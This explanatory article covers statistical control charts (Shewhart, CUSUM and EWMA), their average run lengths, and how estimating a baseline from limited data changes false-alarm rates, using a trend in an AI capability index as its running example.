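# Estimated baselines and false alarms in charts that monitor AI trends

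## What does a trend-monitoring chart do, and why does it need a baseline?

A control chart is a statistical tool for deciding, as measurements arrive, whether the process behind them has changed. Walter Shewhart proposed the first one in 1924. Factories adopted it to monitor quality, and hospitals and public-health agencies now use similar charts. Every such chart compares new data with a baseline, which is the level or trend that the data follow before any change, including their ordinary noise. While the process follows its baseline, it is "in control", and any alarm is false. Textbook theory usually treats the baseline as known, but in practice users have to estimate it from past data. The less data they have, the less reliable the chart's stated false-alarm rate is.

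Measures of AI progress pose the same problem. On 9 November 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, a model that scored 174 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single scale of model capability built by the research organisation Epoch AI from many benchmarks. The previous record was 169. Using data from 1 September, Epoch AI had fitted a straight line through 13 record-setting models. The line rises by 14 points a year and stands at about 168 in the week of the release, with a 90% prediction interval from roughly 164 to 174. The new score was about six points above the line, at the upper edge of the interval. If the old trend had continued, about one new record in twenty would score above the interval.

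The high score could mean that progress had sped up, or that one model happened to score high. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) noted in *The Epoch Brief* that the score was above the earlier trend but called it "just one data point". Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra soon joined it at the top of the index, which left two high points to explain. A control chart uses a rule, set in advance, for how many such points, and how high, should count as a change.

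### Phase I and Phase II

Control charts are used in two main stages. In Phase I, the analyst checks past observations in time order for outliers and shifts, works out what normal variation looks like, fits a model to it and sets the limits for later use (Zwetsloot, Jones-Farmer and Woodall, 2023, *Monitoring univariate processes using control charts*). In Phase II, the analyst compares each new point with the Phase I baseline as it arrives.

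Jones-Farmer, Woodall and colleagues (2014) explain in *An Overview of Phase I Analysis for Process Improvement and Monitoring* why Phase I is hard. Judging whether past data are stable requires a model of the process, but fitting a model makes sense only if the data are stable. They know of no clear way around this circularity, and recommend plotting the data, investigating odd points before deleting any, and alternating between checking stability and fitting the model.

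Searching a past series for a breakpoint is Phase I work. The analyst already has the whole series, tries possible dates for a break, and checks whether two separate levels or lines fit much better than one. Epoch AI reports such a break in the best ECI scores, which rose by 6 points a year among older models and by 14 a year from September 2024, when the first "reasoning" models appeared (models that work through a problem at length before they answer). A finding like this determines which points belong in the baseline. Jones-Farmer and colleagues warn against estimating one baseline from data on both sides of a change point, and the 14-point line accordingly uses only reasoning models.

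Such a breakpoint is not an alarm, however, because the search uses data from long after the break to locate it. The estimated date therefore doesn't show how soon an observer could have detected the change. Jones-Farmer and colleagues note that speed of detection doesn't matter for a fixed set of past data. The important measure there is the probability that a stable series produces at least one signal. That probability applies to one search of one data set. An analyst who reruns the search after every new model risks another false signal each time, so the error rate of a single search no longer applies. Live monitoring needs a rule with known error rates under repeated use.

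### Three charts

The three standard rules all start from the same standardised value,

$$z_t = \frac{x_t - \mu}{\sigma},$$

where $x_t$ is the new observation, $\mu$ the baseline mean and $\sigma$ the baseline standard deviation. A value of $z_t = 2$ means that the point is two standard deviations above the baseline.

The Shewhart chart tests each point separately. It raises an alarm when $z_t$ is above $c$ or below $-c$, usually with $c = 3$ (the "three-sigma" rule). A control limit is the value that a charted statistic must cross to raise an alarm, so this chart's control limits are $\pm c$. Because each test uses only the latest point, the chart is good at catching a large jump as it happens, but with $c = 3$, five points in a row at two standard deviations raise no alarm.

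The cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, which E. S. Page proposed in 1954, adds the deviations up. Its one-sided form, for detecting increases, is

$$S_t = \max(0,\; S_{t-1} + z_t - k), \qquad S_0 = 0,$$

with an alarm when $S_t$ reaches $h$. The constant $k$ is an allowance that the formula deducts at every step. In control, $z_t$ averages zero, so the sum drifts down by $k$ per point and the maximum holds it at zero. After a shift upwards of $\delta$ standard deviations the sum climbs by about $\delta - k$ per point, if $\delta$ is larger than $k$. Zwetsloot and Woodall (2017), in *A head-to-head comparative study of the conditional performance of control charts*, give the common rule for choosing $k$: half the size of the smallest shift that the user wants to detect quickly. For a shift of one standard deviation that means $k = 0.5$. A second sum with the signs reversed would watch for decreases.

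The exponentially weighted moving average, or EWMA, dates from 1959 and is a running average that gives recent points more weight:

$$E_t = \lambda z_t + (1-\lambda) E_{t-1}, \qquad E_0 = 0.$$

Here $\lambda$ lies between 0 and 1. The latest point has weight $\lambda$, the one before it $\lambda(1-\lambda)$, and so on. The chart signals an alarm when $E_t$ leaves the band $\pm L\sqrt{\lambda/(2-\lambda)}$. The square root is the long-run standard deviation of $E_t$, and $L$ sets the width of the band. With $\lambda = 1$, the EWMA is a Shewhart chart.

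The example below uses seven invented values of $z_t$ to show how the sums behave. The CUSUM has $k = 0.5$ and $h = 5$. The EWMA has $\lambda = 0.2$ and $L = 2.938$, so its upper limit is 0.98.

| Point | $z_t$ | $z_t - k$ | CUSUM $S_t$ | EWMA $E_t$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | −0.1 | 0 | 0.08 |
| 2 | −0.9 | −1.4 | 0 | −0.12 |
| 3 | 1.2 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.15 |
| 4 | 1.6 | 1.1 | 1.8 | 0.44 |
| 5 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 2.1 | 0.51 |
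| 6 | 1.9 | 1.4 | 3.5 | 0.79 |
| 7 | 2.1 | 1.6 | 5.1 (alarm) | 1.05 (alarm) |

At point 1 the sum would be 0 + 0.4 − 0.5 = −0.1, which the formula replaces with 0. Point 2 leaves it there. From point 3 every value is larger than the allowance and the sum grows, passing 5 at point 7. The Shewhart chart never gives an alarm, since no single value comes near 3. The CUSUM also gives a rough idea of what happened: it last stood at zero at point 2, and the five points since then average 1.52 standard deviations above the baseline. (That average will tend to run high, because the alarm comes sooner when the noise happens to push upwards.)

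### Run lengths, false alarms and delay

The run length is the number of points up to and including the first alarm. It varies by chance, so statisticians describe a chart by its average run length, or ARL. A good chart has a long ARL while the process is in control, when every alarm is false, and a short ARL after a real change.

For a Shewhart chart the in-control ARL takes only a few lines to derive. Suppose that $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are known exactly, that the noise is normal and that the points are independent. A normal variable exceeds 3 with probability 0.00135 and falls below −3 equally often, so the false-alarm rate per point is $p = 0.0027$. For the first alarm to come at point $t$, the first $t-1$ points must stay inside the limits and the next must fall outside:

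$$P(T = t) = (1-p)^{t-1}\,p.$$

This is the geometric distribution, whose mean is $1/p$. The in-control ARL is therefore 1/0.0027, or about 370, which is the standard figure. *On the design of control charts with guaranteed conditional performance* (Does, Goedhart and Woodall, 2020) also gives this figure. A chart with only an upper limit would have half the false-alarm rate and an ARL of about 741.

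False alarms can still come early when the average run length (ARL) is 370. The chance of at least one within $n$ points is $1-(1-p)^n$, which is 2.7% for 10 points, 7.8% for 30 and 12.6% for 50, and passes one half at point 257. The run lengths of other charts follow a roughly similar pattern. *A Method for Detecting Life-Threatening Signals in Serum Potassium Level* (2016), on blood tests after heart attacks, uses this pattern to convert an ARL into a false-alarm rate over a fixed horizon. With an ARL of 180, the chance of a false alarm within 60 measurements is $1-e^{-60/180}$, or 28%. Reducing that chance to 5% requires an ARL of about 1,200.

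A "false-alarm rate" means little without a stated period. *Nonparametric Change-Point Detection for Modern Data* (2026) distinguishes three requirements: a minimum ARL, a cap on the chance of a false alarm by a stated horizon, and a cap on that chance over the whole future. A chart with a constant false-alarm rate per point can meet either of the first two but not the third, because it is certain to give a false alarm eventually.

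The step from $p$ to $1/p$ also assumes that the points are independent, which is doubtful for AI models that share makers and methods. *Statistical process control via p-values* (2026) proves that, without independence, a false-alarm rate of at most $\alpha$ at each point guarantees only an ARL of at least $1/(2\alpha) + 1/2$. The proof adds up the chances of an alarm at each point, as if at most one point could raise an alarm. For $\alpha = 0.0027$, the guaranteed ARL is 186, about half the textbook value.

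Research papers mostly use an in-control ARL of 200 or 370, but Zwetsloot and colleagues recommend that users choose it based on the application and on how serious false alarms are compared with missed ones. They mention a chart of mosquito counts whose designers aimed for ten years between false signals, which meant an ARL of 10 for yearly data and 120 for monthly data. The 13 models behind the ECI line arrived at about seven a year, so an ARL of 370 would be more than fifty years. An observer who raised an alarm whenever a model beat the top of a 90% prediction interval would have a false-alarm rate of 5% per point. If the points were independent, the ARL would be 20, or under three years, and there would be a 40% chance of a false alarm within ten models. According to Does and colleagues, people who see too many false alarms start to ignore the chart.

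Wider limits also delay the detection of real changes. The detection delay is the number of points between a change and the alarm. It is usually summarized by the conditional expected delay, $E[T - \nu \mid T > \nu]$, where $T$ is the time of the alarm and $\nu$ is the time of the change. The condition leaves out runs that had already ended in a false alarm. *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a survey of the statistician Gary Lorden's work, explains that among charts with a given in-control ARL, none has the shortest delay for every possible time of change. Lorden therefore compared charts by their worst-case delay.

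For changes that are present from the first charted point, the delay can be read off as an ARL. The textbook chapter *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* gives these values for two-sided charts with known parameters, with the CUSUM and EWMA settings of the worked example:

| Shift in the mean, in standard deviations | Shewhart, three-sigma | CUSUM | EWMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (in control) | 370 | 465 | 465 |
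| 0.5 | 155 | 38 | 40 |
| 1 | 44 | 10.4 | 10.4 |
| 2 | 6.3 | 4.0 | 3.7 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 2.6 | 2.4 |

The CUSUM needs about 10 points to detect a shift of one standard deviation, while the Shewhart chart needs 44. The CUSUM also has the longer in-control ARL. The Shewhart chart does better only for the largest shift in the table. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (2021) attributes the Shewhart chart's weakness to the information it loses by ignoring past observations. Zwetsloot and colleagues recommend running a Shewhart chart, to catch jumps and isolated outliers, alongside a CUSUM or an EWMA, to catch small lasting shifts. They also caution against judging a chart only on changes that begin at the first point, since some designs detect those well but later changes badly.

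### Charting a trend

All of this assumes a level baseline. A series that climbs by 14 points a year would cross any fixed upper limit in time, and the alarm would report nothing except that the climb had gone on. The remedy is to chart the distance from the trend. The analyst fits a line $a + b\,t$ to the Phase I data, subtracts it from each new score $y_t$, and divides what is left, the residual, by the typical size $s$ of the scatter about the line:

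$$z_t = \frac{y_t - (a + b\,t)}{s}.$$

Here $t$ is the release date rather than the position in the sequence, because models are released at uneven intervals. On the ECI line, GPT-5.5 Pro (April 2026) has a residual of about +1.6 points and GPT-5 Pro (October 2025) has one of about −2. Any of the three charts can take the standardised residuals as its input. If progress speeds up permanently, the residuals grow every month instead of stepping to a new level and staying there, so the delays in the table above are only a rough guide.

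If $s$ is calculated from the baseline residuals, it will tend to understate how far a new point will fall from the line, because least squares, the usual way to fit a line, picks the $a$ and $b$ that minimize the sum of those squared residuals. For charts of residuals, Zwetsloot and colleagues therefore advise splitting the Phase I data. The analyst fits the model to the earlier part, then predicts each point of the later part one step ahead and sets the control limits from the errors. With 13 baseline points, an even split would leave six or seven for each task.

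## Why does an estimated baseline raise the false-alarm rate?

A plug-in chart uses the estimated mean and standard deviation of the baseline as though they were exact, and its false alarms can come far more often than the design says. The reasons are easiest to see with a level baseline, $m$ past observations and independent normal noise. (A fitted slope adds an error of its own, which grows as monitoring moves further from the baseline period.)

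### What a plug-in chart plots

Write $\hat\mu$ and $\hat\sigma$ for the estimated mean and standard deviation. Instead of the true standardised value, the chart plots

$$Y_t = \frac{x_t - \hat\mu}{\hat\sigma}.$$

Jones, Champ and Rigdon (2001), in *Performance Analysis of Exponentially Weighted Moving Average Charts When Parameters Are Estimated*, rewrote this value so that the estimation errors stand apart from the new data. The rewriting needs three quantities:

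$$v_t = \frac{x_t - \mu}{\sigma}, \qquad Z = \frac{\sqrt{m}\,(\hat\mu - \mu)}{\sigma}, \qquad Q = \frac{\hat\sigma}{\sigma}.$$

Here $v_t$ is the value that a chart with a perfect baseline would plot. $Z$ is the error in the estimated mean, counted in standard errors. An average of $m$ observations has a standard error of $\sigma/\sqrt{m}$, so $Z$ follows a standard normal distribution, and it is positive when the estimate is too high. $Q$ is the ratio of the estimated standard deviation to the true one. Since $x_t = \mu + \sigma v_t$ and $\hat\mu = \mu + \sigma Z/\sqrt{m}$, the numerator of $Y_t$ equals $\sigma(v_t - Z/\sqrt{m})$. Dividing by $\hat\sigma = Q\sigma$ gives

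$$Y_t = \frac{1}{Q}\left(v_t - \frac{Z}{\sqrt{m}}\right).$$

With a perfect baseline, $Z = 0$ and $Q = 1$, so $Y_t = v_t$. With ten baseline points, the standard error of the mean is 0.316 standard deviations, and the estimated mean is off by more than that in about a third of baselines. $Q$ lies between 0.7 and 1.2 in roughly 70% of them.

The baseline data fix $Z$ and $Q$, so every later value carries the same two errors, and only $v_t$ changes from one new point to the next. *A Review of Measurement System Uncertainty Handoffs Across the Manufacturing Decision Lifecycle* (Jiang and Yang, 2026) describes the control limits as random when the user estimates them and fixed once the chart is running. *CUSUM Average Run Length* (Lombard and Hawkins, 2019) points out that, as a result, the charted values do not follow the standard normal distribution and are not independent of one another.

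The dependence is slight for any one pair of charted values, but it adds up over many points. If $Q = 1$, any two charted values have a correlation of $1/(m+1)$, or 0.09 with ten baseline points, however far apart they are. The sum of $n$ charted values has variance $n + n^2/m$, while the chart is designed for independent standard normal values, whose sum has variance $n$. With ten baseline points, the variance is double the design value after ten new points.

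An error in the standard deviation instead moves the control limits. On a three-sigma chart, $Y_t$ crosses a limit when $v_t - Z/\sqrt{m}$ is beyond $\pm 3Q$. If $Q$ is 0.8, the limits that the user believes are at three standard deviations are really at 2.4. *Effects of Standard Deviation Estimation on The X̄ Control Chart*, by Jardim, Chakraborti and Epprecht, treats the case in which the mean is exactly right. The false-alarm rate per point is then $2\Phi(-3Q)$, where $\Phi(a)$ is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below $a$. For $Q = 0.8$ the rate is 1.6% and the ARL is 61. For $Q = 1.2$ the rate is 0.03% and the ARL is over 3,000.

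Underestimating the standard deviation can raise the false-alarm rate by much more than overestimating it can lower the rate, as Jardim, Chakraborti and Epprecht note. A 20% underestimate multiplies the intended rate of 0.27% by six, while an overestimate of any size can lower it by at most 0.27 percentage points. Underestimates are also slightly more common. With ten baseline points, the usual sample standard deviation is below the true value 56% of the time. Estimation error affects CUSUMs too. *Nonparametric Cusum Charts for Angular Data* (2017) cites a realistic example, from a book by Hawkins and Olwell, in which an estimated variance put a CUSUM's true ARL two orders of magnitude away from its nominal value.

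### Why a CUSUM accumulates an error in the mean

A plug-in CUSUM adds up $Y_t - k$. Suppose the baseline has ten points, $Q = 1$, and the estimated mean is one standard error too low. Every charted value is then 0.316 too high. With $k = 0.5$, the sum should drift down by 0.5 per point while the process is in control, but it drifts down by only 0.184, so ordinary noise can carry it to the limit much more easily.

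An error in the estimated mean looks just like a small, lasting shift, and Zwetsloot and Woodall note that a CUSUM will detect it as one. In a sum of $n$ new points, the error's contribution grows in proportion to $n$, while the noise grows like $\sqrt{n}$. If the mean was estimated from $m$ baseline points and is off by one standard error, the two are equal when $n = m$.

A Shewhart chart does not add up deviations over time. In its usual form it also has two limits, and a mistake in the mean moves one closer and the other farther away, which partly cancels the effect. Zwetsloot and Woodall compared two-sided charts that would have an ARL of 200 with a perfect baseline. With 50 baseline points, a one-standard-error mistake in the mean is 0.14 standard deviations, which for their designs lowers the Shewhart ARL to about 184 and the CUSUM ARL to about 140. In their simulations, the Shewhart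 chart's ARL depended almost entirely on $Q$, while the ARLs of the CUSUM and the EWMA depended on both errors.

They add that a chart tuned to smaller shifts is more likely to react to an error in the estimated mean. For example, an error of 0.316 exceeds an allowance of $k = 0.25$, so the sum climbs steadily even though nothing has changed. At $k = 0.5$ and ten baseline points, the error still exceeds the allowance for about 6% of baselines.

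### A worked example

Gandy and Kvaløy (2011), in *Guaranteed Conditional Performance of Control Charts via Bootstrap Methods*, illustrate the problem with a one-sided CUSUM that has $k = 0.5$ and $h = 2.84$. They take the standard deviation as known, so $Q = 1$ and only the mean can be wrong. The ARL of such a chart follows closely from an approximation by the statistician David Siegmund:

$$\text{ARL} \approx \frac{e^{-2Db} + 2Db - 1}{2D^2}, \qquad b = h + 1.166.$$

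$D$ is the drift, the average amount that each point adds to the sum before any negative total is reset to zero. The constant 1.166 corrects for the sum overshooting its limit, which happens because the sum moves in jumps. When $D = 0$, the formula reduces to $b^2$. Chen, Yang and Yao (2018), in *A new multivariate CUSUM chart using principal components*, checked the approximation against simulations of charts with in-control ARLs of 200 and 500. The approximation was mostly within about 2% of the simulated values for stable processes and for shifts of up to one standard deviation, but it was too low for large shifts.

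With a perfect baseline, $D = -k = -0.5$ and $b = 4.006$, so $2Db = -4.006$ and

$$\text{ARL} \approx \frac{e^{4.006} - 4.006 - 1}{0.5} = \frac{54.93 - 5.01}{0.5} \approx 99.8.$$

An error in the mean changes the drift to $D = -k - Z/\sqrt{m}$. With ten baseline points and a mean one standard error too low, $Z = -1$ and $D = -0.184$. The exponential term falls from 54.93 to 4.36, and the ARL is about 28. If the mean is one standard error too high, $D = -0.816$ and the ARL is about 514. The table also covers means that are off by two standard errors. Its last column converts each ARL into the chance of a false alarm within 20 points, assuming that the run length is exponential. This approximation is rough for the shortest ARLs.

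| Error in the mean, $Z$ | Drift $D$ | In-control ARL | Chance of a false alarm within 20 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 (estimate too low) | +0.13 | 12 | 82% |
| −1 | −0.18 | 28 | 51% |
| 0 | −0.50 | 100 | 18% |
| +1 | −0.82 | 514 | 4% |
| +2 (estimate too high) | −1.13 | 3,395 | 0.6% |

The data behind the ECI line include seven record-setting models a year. At that pace, a chart with an ARL of 100 runs for about 14 years on average between a fresh start and a false alarm, while a chart with an ARL of 28 runs for four years.

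A one-sided Shewhart chart with the same design ARL of 100 has its limit at 2.33 standard deviations. The same mistakes of one standard error change its ARL to 45 or 243. This effect is considerably larger than on the two-sided chart, because there is no second limit to offset the first, but the range is still much narrower than the CUSUM's 28 to 514.

A baseline error that lengthens the ARL also delays the detection of real changes. Suppose the true mean rises by one standard deviation just as monitoring begins. By the same formula, a CUSUM with a perfect baseline takes about 6.0 points on average to raise the alarm. The average delay grows to 10.4 points if the estimated mean was one standard error too high, because the baseline error offsets part of the rise, and falls to 4.2 if the estimate was one standard error too low. These two delays average 7.3 points, which is longer than 6.0.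 This helps explain why, as Jones, Champ and Rigdon report for the EWMA, estimation can cause substantially more false alarms and yet make the chart less sensitive to real changes.

### One baseline or all possible baselines

Each ARL in the table is a conditional ARL, the average run length of a chart built on one particular set of baseline data. It averages over all the data that might follow, with $Z$ and $Q$ held fixed. In the conditional expected delay, by contrast, the condition is that no earlier alarm has occurred.

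Once $Z$ and $Q$ are fixed, the charted values are independent of one another again. For a chart that tests each point separately, the run length therefore still follows a geometric distribution, with a false-alarm rate that depends on the baseline. Does and colleagues give the conditional ARL of a Shewhart chart as one divided by this rate. Nascimento, Batista and colleagues (2026), in *Sensor Monitoring Towards Industry 4.0*, prove the same for a chart that follows several variables at once. Across all possible baselines, however, the run length follows a mixture of many geometric distributions, some with short averages and some with very long ones, and this mixture is not geometric.

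Researchers commonly summarise the mixture by the average of the conditional ARL over all baseline samples (AARL) and its standard deviation (SDARL). The SDARL measures how much the ARL differs between users who follow the same procedure with different data. In the worked example, with ten baseline points and a known standard deviation, the AARL is about 504 and the SDARL is about 4,300. The median is 100, the conditional ARL at $Z = 0$, because the conditional ARL rises with $Z$ and half of all baselines have a negative $Z$.

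The average ARL of 504 is five times the design value, although half of the charts fall short of that value. About 31% of baselines give an ARL below 50. The average is high because nearly half of it comes from the 2.3% of baselines whose mean is more than two standard errors too high. The standard deviation is also a poor guide to short ARLs. No ARL can be less than 1, so a standard deviation of 4,300 around an average of 504 reflects almost only the upper tail. The standard deviation becomes more informative with long baselines, for which Nascimento, Batista and colleagues show that the spread shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{m}$. Halving the spread then takes four times as much data.

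### A higher average with more early alarms

Estimation can raise the average ARL and also make early false alarms more common, as two rows of the table show. If half of all users had $Z = -1$ and the other half $Z = +1$, their average ARL would be (28 + 514)/2 = 271, well above 100. Their average chance of a false alarm within 20 points would be about 27%, well above 18%. Although the errors in the mean cancel, their effects don't. An ARL of 100 can fall by at most 99 but can rise without limit, so the increases outweigh the decreases in the average. The chance of an early alarm starts at 18%, so it also has much more room to rise than to fall.

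Over the full range of $Z$, estimating the baseline likewise makes very short and very long runs more common and middling ones less common. The chance of a false alarm within 20 points rises from about 18% with a perfect baseline to about 25% with ten baseline points. With ten baseline points, about 14% of charts would run for 500 points without a false alarm, compared with 0.7% with a perfect baseline. *Run length distributions and economic design of X̄ charts* found numerically that an unknown variance also increases the area under both tails of the run-length distribution.

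*On the Use of the Expected ARL Metric for Control Charts* (2017) explains another exception to the rule that the ARL is one divided by the false-alarm rate. The rule holds for each estimated Shewhart chart but not for averages across charts. In the one-sided Shewhart example, the ARLs of 45 and 243 average 144. The corresponding false-alarm rates of 2.2% and 0.4% per point average 1.3%, and one divided by that is only 76. Someone who looked only at the average ARL would conclude that estimation had made the chart safer than its design ARL of 100, when it had actually raised the average false-alarm rate from 1% to 1.3%.

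For this reason, correcting the average ARL can make matters worse. In the CUSUM example, the average of 504 suggests lowering the limit. Reducing $h$ from 2.84 to about 2.06 would bring the average down to 100, but would also lower the median to about 42. Gandy and Kvaløy make the same objection to such corrections. In their example, the corrections go in the wrong direction and produce more short ARLs.

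Someone running a single chart has one baseline sample, and its errors remain for as long as the chart keeps that baseline. Restarting the sum after a false alarm does not help, because $Z$ and $Q$ stay the same and the next false alarm is likely to come just as soon. A second chart on the same data is not an independent check either, because a Shewhart chart and a CUSUM that share a baseline also share its errors. Gandy and Kvaløy, Does and colleagues, and Jardim, Chakraborti and Epprecht all argue that the conditional ARL is the relevant measure for these users. The average over baselines would apply to someone who collected fresh baseline data after every alarm, and Lombard and Hawkins defend it on that ground for self-starting charts, which re-estimate the baseline as they go.

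The user cannot calculate the conditional ARL of their own chart, because that requires the true mean and standard deviation, but they can calculate how it varies across the baselines they might have drawn, including how often it falls below an acceptable value. In the worked example, a user who wants an ARL of at least 100 has an even chance of getting it.

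## How large is the effect, and how much baseline data would remove it?

Textbooks have long advised estimating a baseline from 20 to 40 subgroups of about five measurements each, or about 100 to 200 measurements in total. A subgroup is a small batch taken at about the same time, and its average becomes one point on the chart. As Does and colleagues observe, the standard multiplier in the textbook control limits depends on the size of each subgroup but not on the number of subgroups, so a user with 20 subgroups sets the limits in the same way as a user with 2,000.

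In 1993 the statistician C. P. Quesenberry concluded that users need considerably more baseline data. He recommended about 300 points when measurements come singly, and $400/(n-1)$ subgroups when they come in subgroups of $n$. With subgroups of five, that is 100 subgroups, or 500 measurements. He wanted the chart to behave, on average over all its users, as though the mean and standard deviation were known.

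In 2001, Jones and colleagues studied how much estimation increases early false alarms in the EWMA chart. The amount of baseline data they recommended depends on $\lambda$, the weight of the latest point. For subgroups of five and a target ARL of 200, they recommended 100 subgroups at $\lambda = 1$, where the EWMA is a Shewhart chart, but 400 at $\lambda = 0.1$. A small $\lambda$ requires more baseline data because the chart averages over many points, which cancels much of the noise but none of the error in the estimated mean.

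The same three researchers, Jones-Farmer, Champ and Rigdon, then gave a way to approximate how a CUSUM chart's run lengths vary when the baseline is an estimate, in *The Run Length Distribution of the CUSUM Chart with Estimated Parameters* (2004). Jensen and colleagues reviewed the field in *Effects of parameter estimation on control chart properties* (2006) and found that many studies of monitoring performance still assumed a known baseline.

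### From the average to the spread between users

Quesenberry's standard allows one user's chart to alarm far too often, as long as another user's alarms too rarely. Albers and Kallenberg drew attention to the size of these differences between users in 2004 and 2005. In 2012 Jones and Steiner, studying a risk-adjusted CUSUM, proposed measuring them by the standard deviation of the conditional ARL (SDARL). Researchers then asked how much data would bring nearly every user's ARL close to the target.

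In 2015, Saleh and colleagues calculated how much baseline data the EWMA chart needs. Zwetsloot, a member of the team, presents the results in her 2016 doctoral thesis, *EWMA Control Charts in Statistical Process Monitoring*. She first checks the 2001 advice against the new measure, then calculates how many subgroups would bring the SDARL down to 10% of the target ARL. Zhang and colleagues had suggested that threshold as reasonable in 2014, although it still leaves noticeable differences between users. Her table is for subgroups of five and a target ARL of 200.

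| $\lambda$ | Subgroups advised in 2001 | Average ARL with that many | SDARL with that many | Subgroups needed for an SDARL of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 400 | 186 | 26 | 600 |
| 0.2 | 300 | 189 | 31 | 700 |
| 0.5 | 200 | 195 | 43 | 900 |
| 1 (Shewhart) | 100 | 202 | 66 | 1,000 |

The older advice brings the average close to 200, but individual charts still differ a good deal. Even with 400 subgroups, or 2,000 measurements, an EWMA with $\lambda = 0.1$ can have an ARL from about 100 to 300. Meeting the 10% standard takes 3,000 to 5,000 measurements, which Zwetsloot considers unrealistic for most applications. For charts that monitor a standard deviation instead of a mean, Does and colleagues cite a similar figure of several thousand.

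The two sets of recommendations rank the charts in opposite orders. The EWMA with the smallest $\lambda$ needs the most data by the 2001 standard and the least by the 2015 standard. The orders differ because only short ARLs produce early false alarms, while the SDARL also reflects long ones. With 30 subgroups, the EWMA with $\lambda = 0.1$ has an average ARL of 134 and an SDARL of 81, against 212 and 143 for the Shewhart chart. The EWMA charts vary less from user to user, but they alarm too often. A user mainly worried about false alarms should therefore give more weight to the older ordering, though not to its sample sizes.

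Zwetsloot also simulated 100,000 baselines of 50 subgroups of five, which is more than the textbooks recommend. With $\lambda = 0.1$, half of the resulting charts had an ARL between about 100 and 180, and 5% had one below 50. At least three quarters of users would therefore get an ARL below the target of 200.

The amount of baseline data needed also grows with the target ARL. At $\lambda = 0.1$, about 400 subgroups of five are enough for a target of 100, but a target of 500 takes 1,000. A longer ARL needs wider limits, which lie further out in the tails of the distribution, where a precise estimate takes more data. Larger subgroups reduce the number of subgroups needed but don't reduce the total number of measurements by much. With ten measurements in each subgroup, a target of 500 still takes about 500 subgroups.

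### Single observations

A new AI model usually adds one score to a trend, so the results for single observations are the closest match. They are also the worst. The common recommendation here is 25 to 50 baseline points, and Zwetsloot concludes that users who follow it have almost no control over their ARL. Her figures, from 10,000 simulated charts for each setting, are again for a target of 200:

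| Baseline points | EWMA ($\lambda = 0.1$): average ARL | EWMA: SDARL | Shewhart: average ARL | Shewhart: SDARL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 249 | 2,061 | 976 | 5,622 |
| 50 | 193 | 235 | 459 | 1,302 |
| 100 | 184 | 123 | 275 | 300 |
| 500 | 194 | 51 | 210 | 79 |
| 1,000 | 197 | 33 | 206 | 55 |
| 5,000 | 199 | 15 | 200 | 23 |

A few very large ARLs dominate the standard deviations in the top rows, so those values are imprecise. In the lower rows, the spread roughly follows the $1/\sqrt{m}$ rule for long baselines. By that rule, the EWMA would reach an SDARL of 20 at about 2,800 baseline points and the Shewhart chart at more than 6,000.

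Part of the difference from the subgroup results comes from how these studies estimate the standard deviation. With single observations, they take the average absolute difference between neighbouring points (the average moving range) and divide it by 1.128. A lasting shift in the baseline affects only one of those differences, so the estimate is robust to such shifts. However, for stable, normally distributed data, this method needs about 65% more points than the ordinary sample standard deviation to be equally precise.

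For the CUSUM, Saleh and colleagues concluded in *CUSUM Charts with Controlled Conditional Performance Under Estimated Parameters* (2016) that the necessary baselines are impractically large. By Siegmund's approximation, a two-sided CUSUM with $k = 0.5$ and a target ARL of 200 needs about 850 subgroups of five to reach an SDARL of 20, or about 5,000 single observations if the standard deviation is estimated from the moving range.

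In *An alternative design of the two-sided CUSUM chart for monitoring the mean* (2019), Diko and colleagues looked at the lower end of the distribution instead of the SDARL. They found that preventing low ARLs takes more baseline data than earlier studies had recommended. As the baseline grows, a plug-in chart's conditional ARLs cluster more tightly around the target, but about half of them remain below it.

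### The three charts on the same baselines

Most of these studies examine one type of chart. Zwetsloot and Woodall instead built a Shewhart chart, a CUSUM and an EWMA from each simulated baseline, so all three had the same estimation errors. They drew 50,000 baselines for each of four designs, which combined 50 or 100 subgroups with one or five measurements per subgroup. All the charts were two-sided, with a target ARL of 200. The Shewhart limits were at 2.807 standard deviations, the CUSUM had $k = 0.5$ and $h = 4.17$, and the EWMA had $\lambda = 0.1$ and $L = 2.454$.

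The next table gives the average ARL for subgroups of five, with the SDARL in brackets. The Shewhart and EWMA values are from Zwetsloot's thesis, which uses the same settings, and the CUSUM values come from Siegmund's approximation.

| Baseline | Shewhart | CUSUM | EWMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 subgroups of five | 206 (100) | about 170 (90) | 147 (68) |
| 100 subgroups of five | 202 (66) | about 180 (60) | 163 (51) |

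The Shewhart chart varies most in both rows. The difference between the charts is much greater with 50 single observations, for which Zwetsloot and Woodall put the Shewhart SDARL at 1,362. The CUSUM again falls between the other two.

Most of this variation comes from errors in the estimated standard deviation. With 50 single observations, a typical error in the moving-range estimate is about 13%. If the mean is exactly right, an underestimate of that size reduces the Shewhart ARL from 200 to about 68, and an overestimate raises it to about 660. The same errors give ARLs of roughly 79 and 590 for the CUSUM, and 97 and 450 for the EWMA. A given percentage error changes the chance of crossing a limit more when the limit is further out, so the Shewhart chart, with limits at 2.807 standard deviations of the charted statistic, is more sensitive to these errors than the EWMA, with limits at 2.454.

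Errors in the mean add to the contrast. An error in either direction shortens the ARL of a two-sided CUSUM or EWMA, because it makes one of the two limits easier to reach. This removes many of the very long ARLs and therefore much of the spread. In the simulations with single observations, Shewhart ARLs reached about 2,500, while EWMA ARLs reached only about 1,000.

Zwetsloot and Woodall conclude that estimation error affects the Shewhart chart most. Its ARL does vary the most between baselines, but a user who wants to avoid false alarms could conclude from the same simulations that the Shewhart chart is affected least. On nearly every baseline, it had a longer ARL than the CUSUM, which nearly always had a longer ARL than the EWMA. Much of the Shewhart chart's extra variation consists of ARLs that are too long, which slow detection but cause no false alarms.

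The gap between the CUSUM and the EWMA was the more surprising result, since the two perform almost identically when the baseline is known. When a shift is smaller than the one the charts are designed for, the EWMA tends to detect it sooner than the CUSUM does. Errors in the estimated mean produce apparent shifts of this kind. The choice of settings probably exaggerates the difference, as Zwetsloot and Woodall acknowledge, because $\lambda = 0.1$ suits slightly smaller shifts than $k = 0.5$ does.

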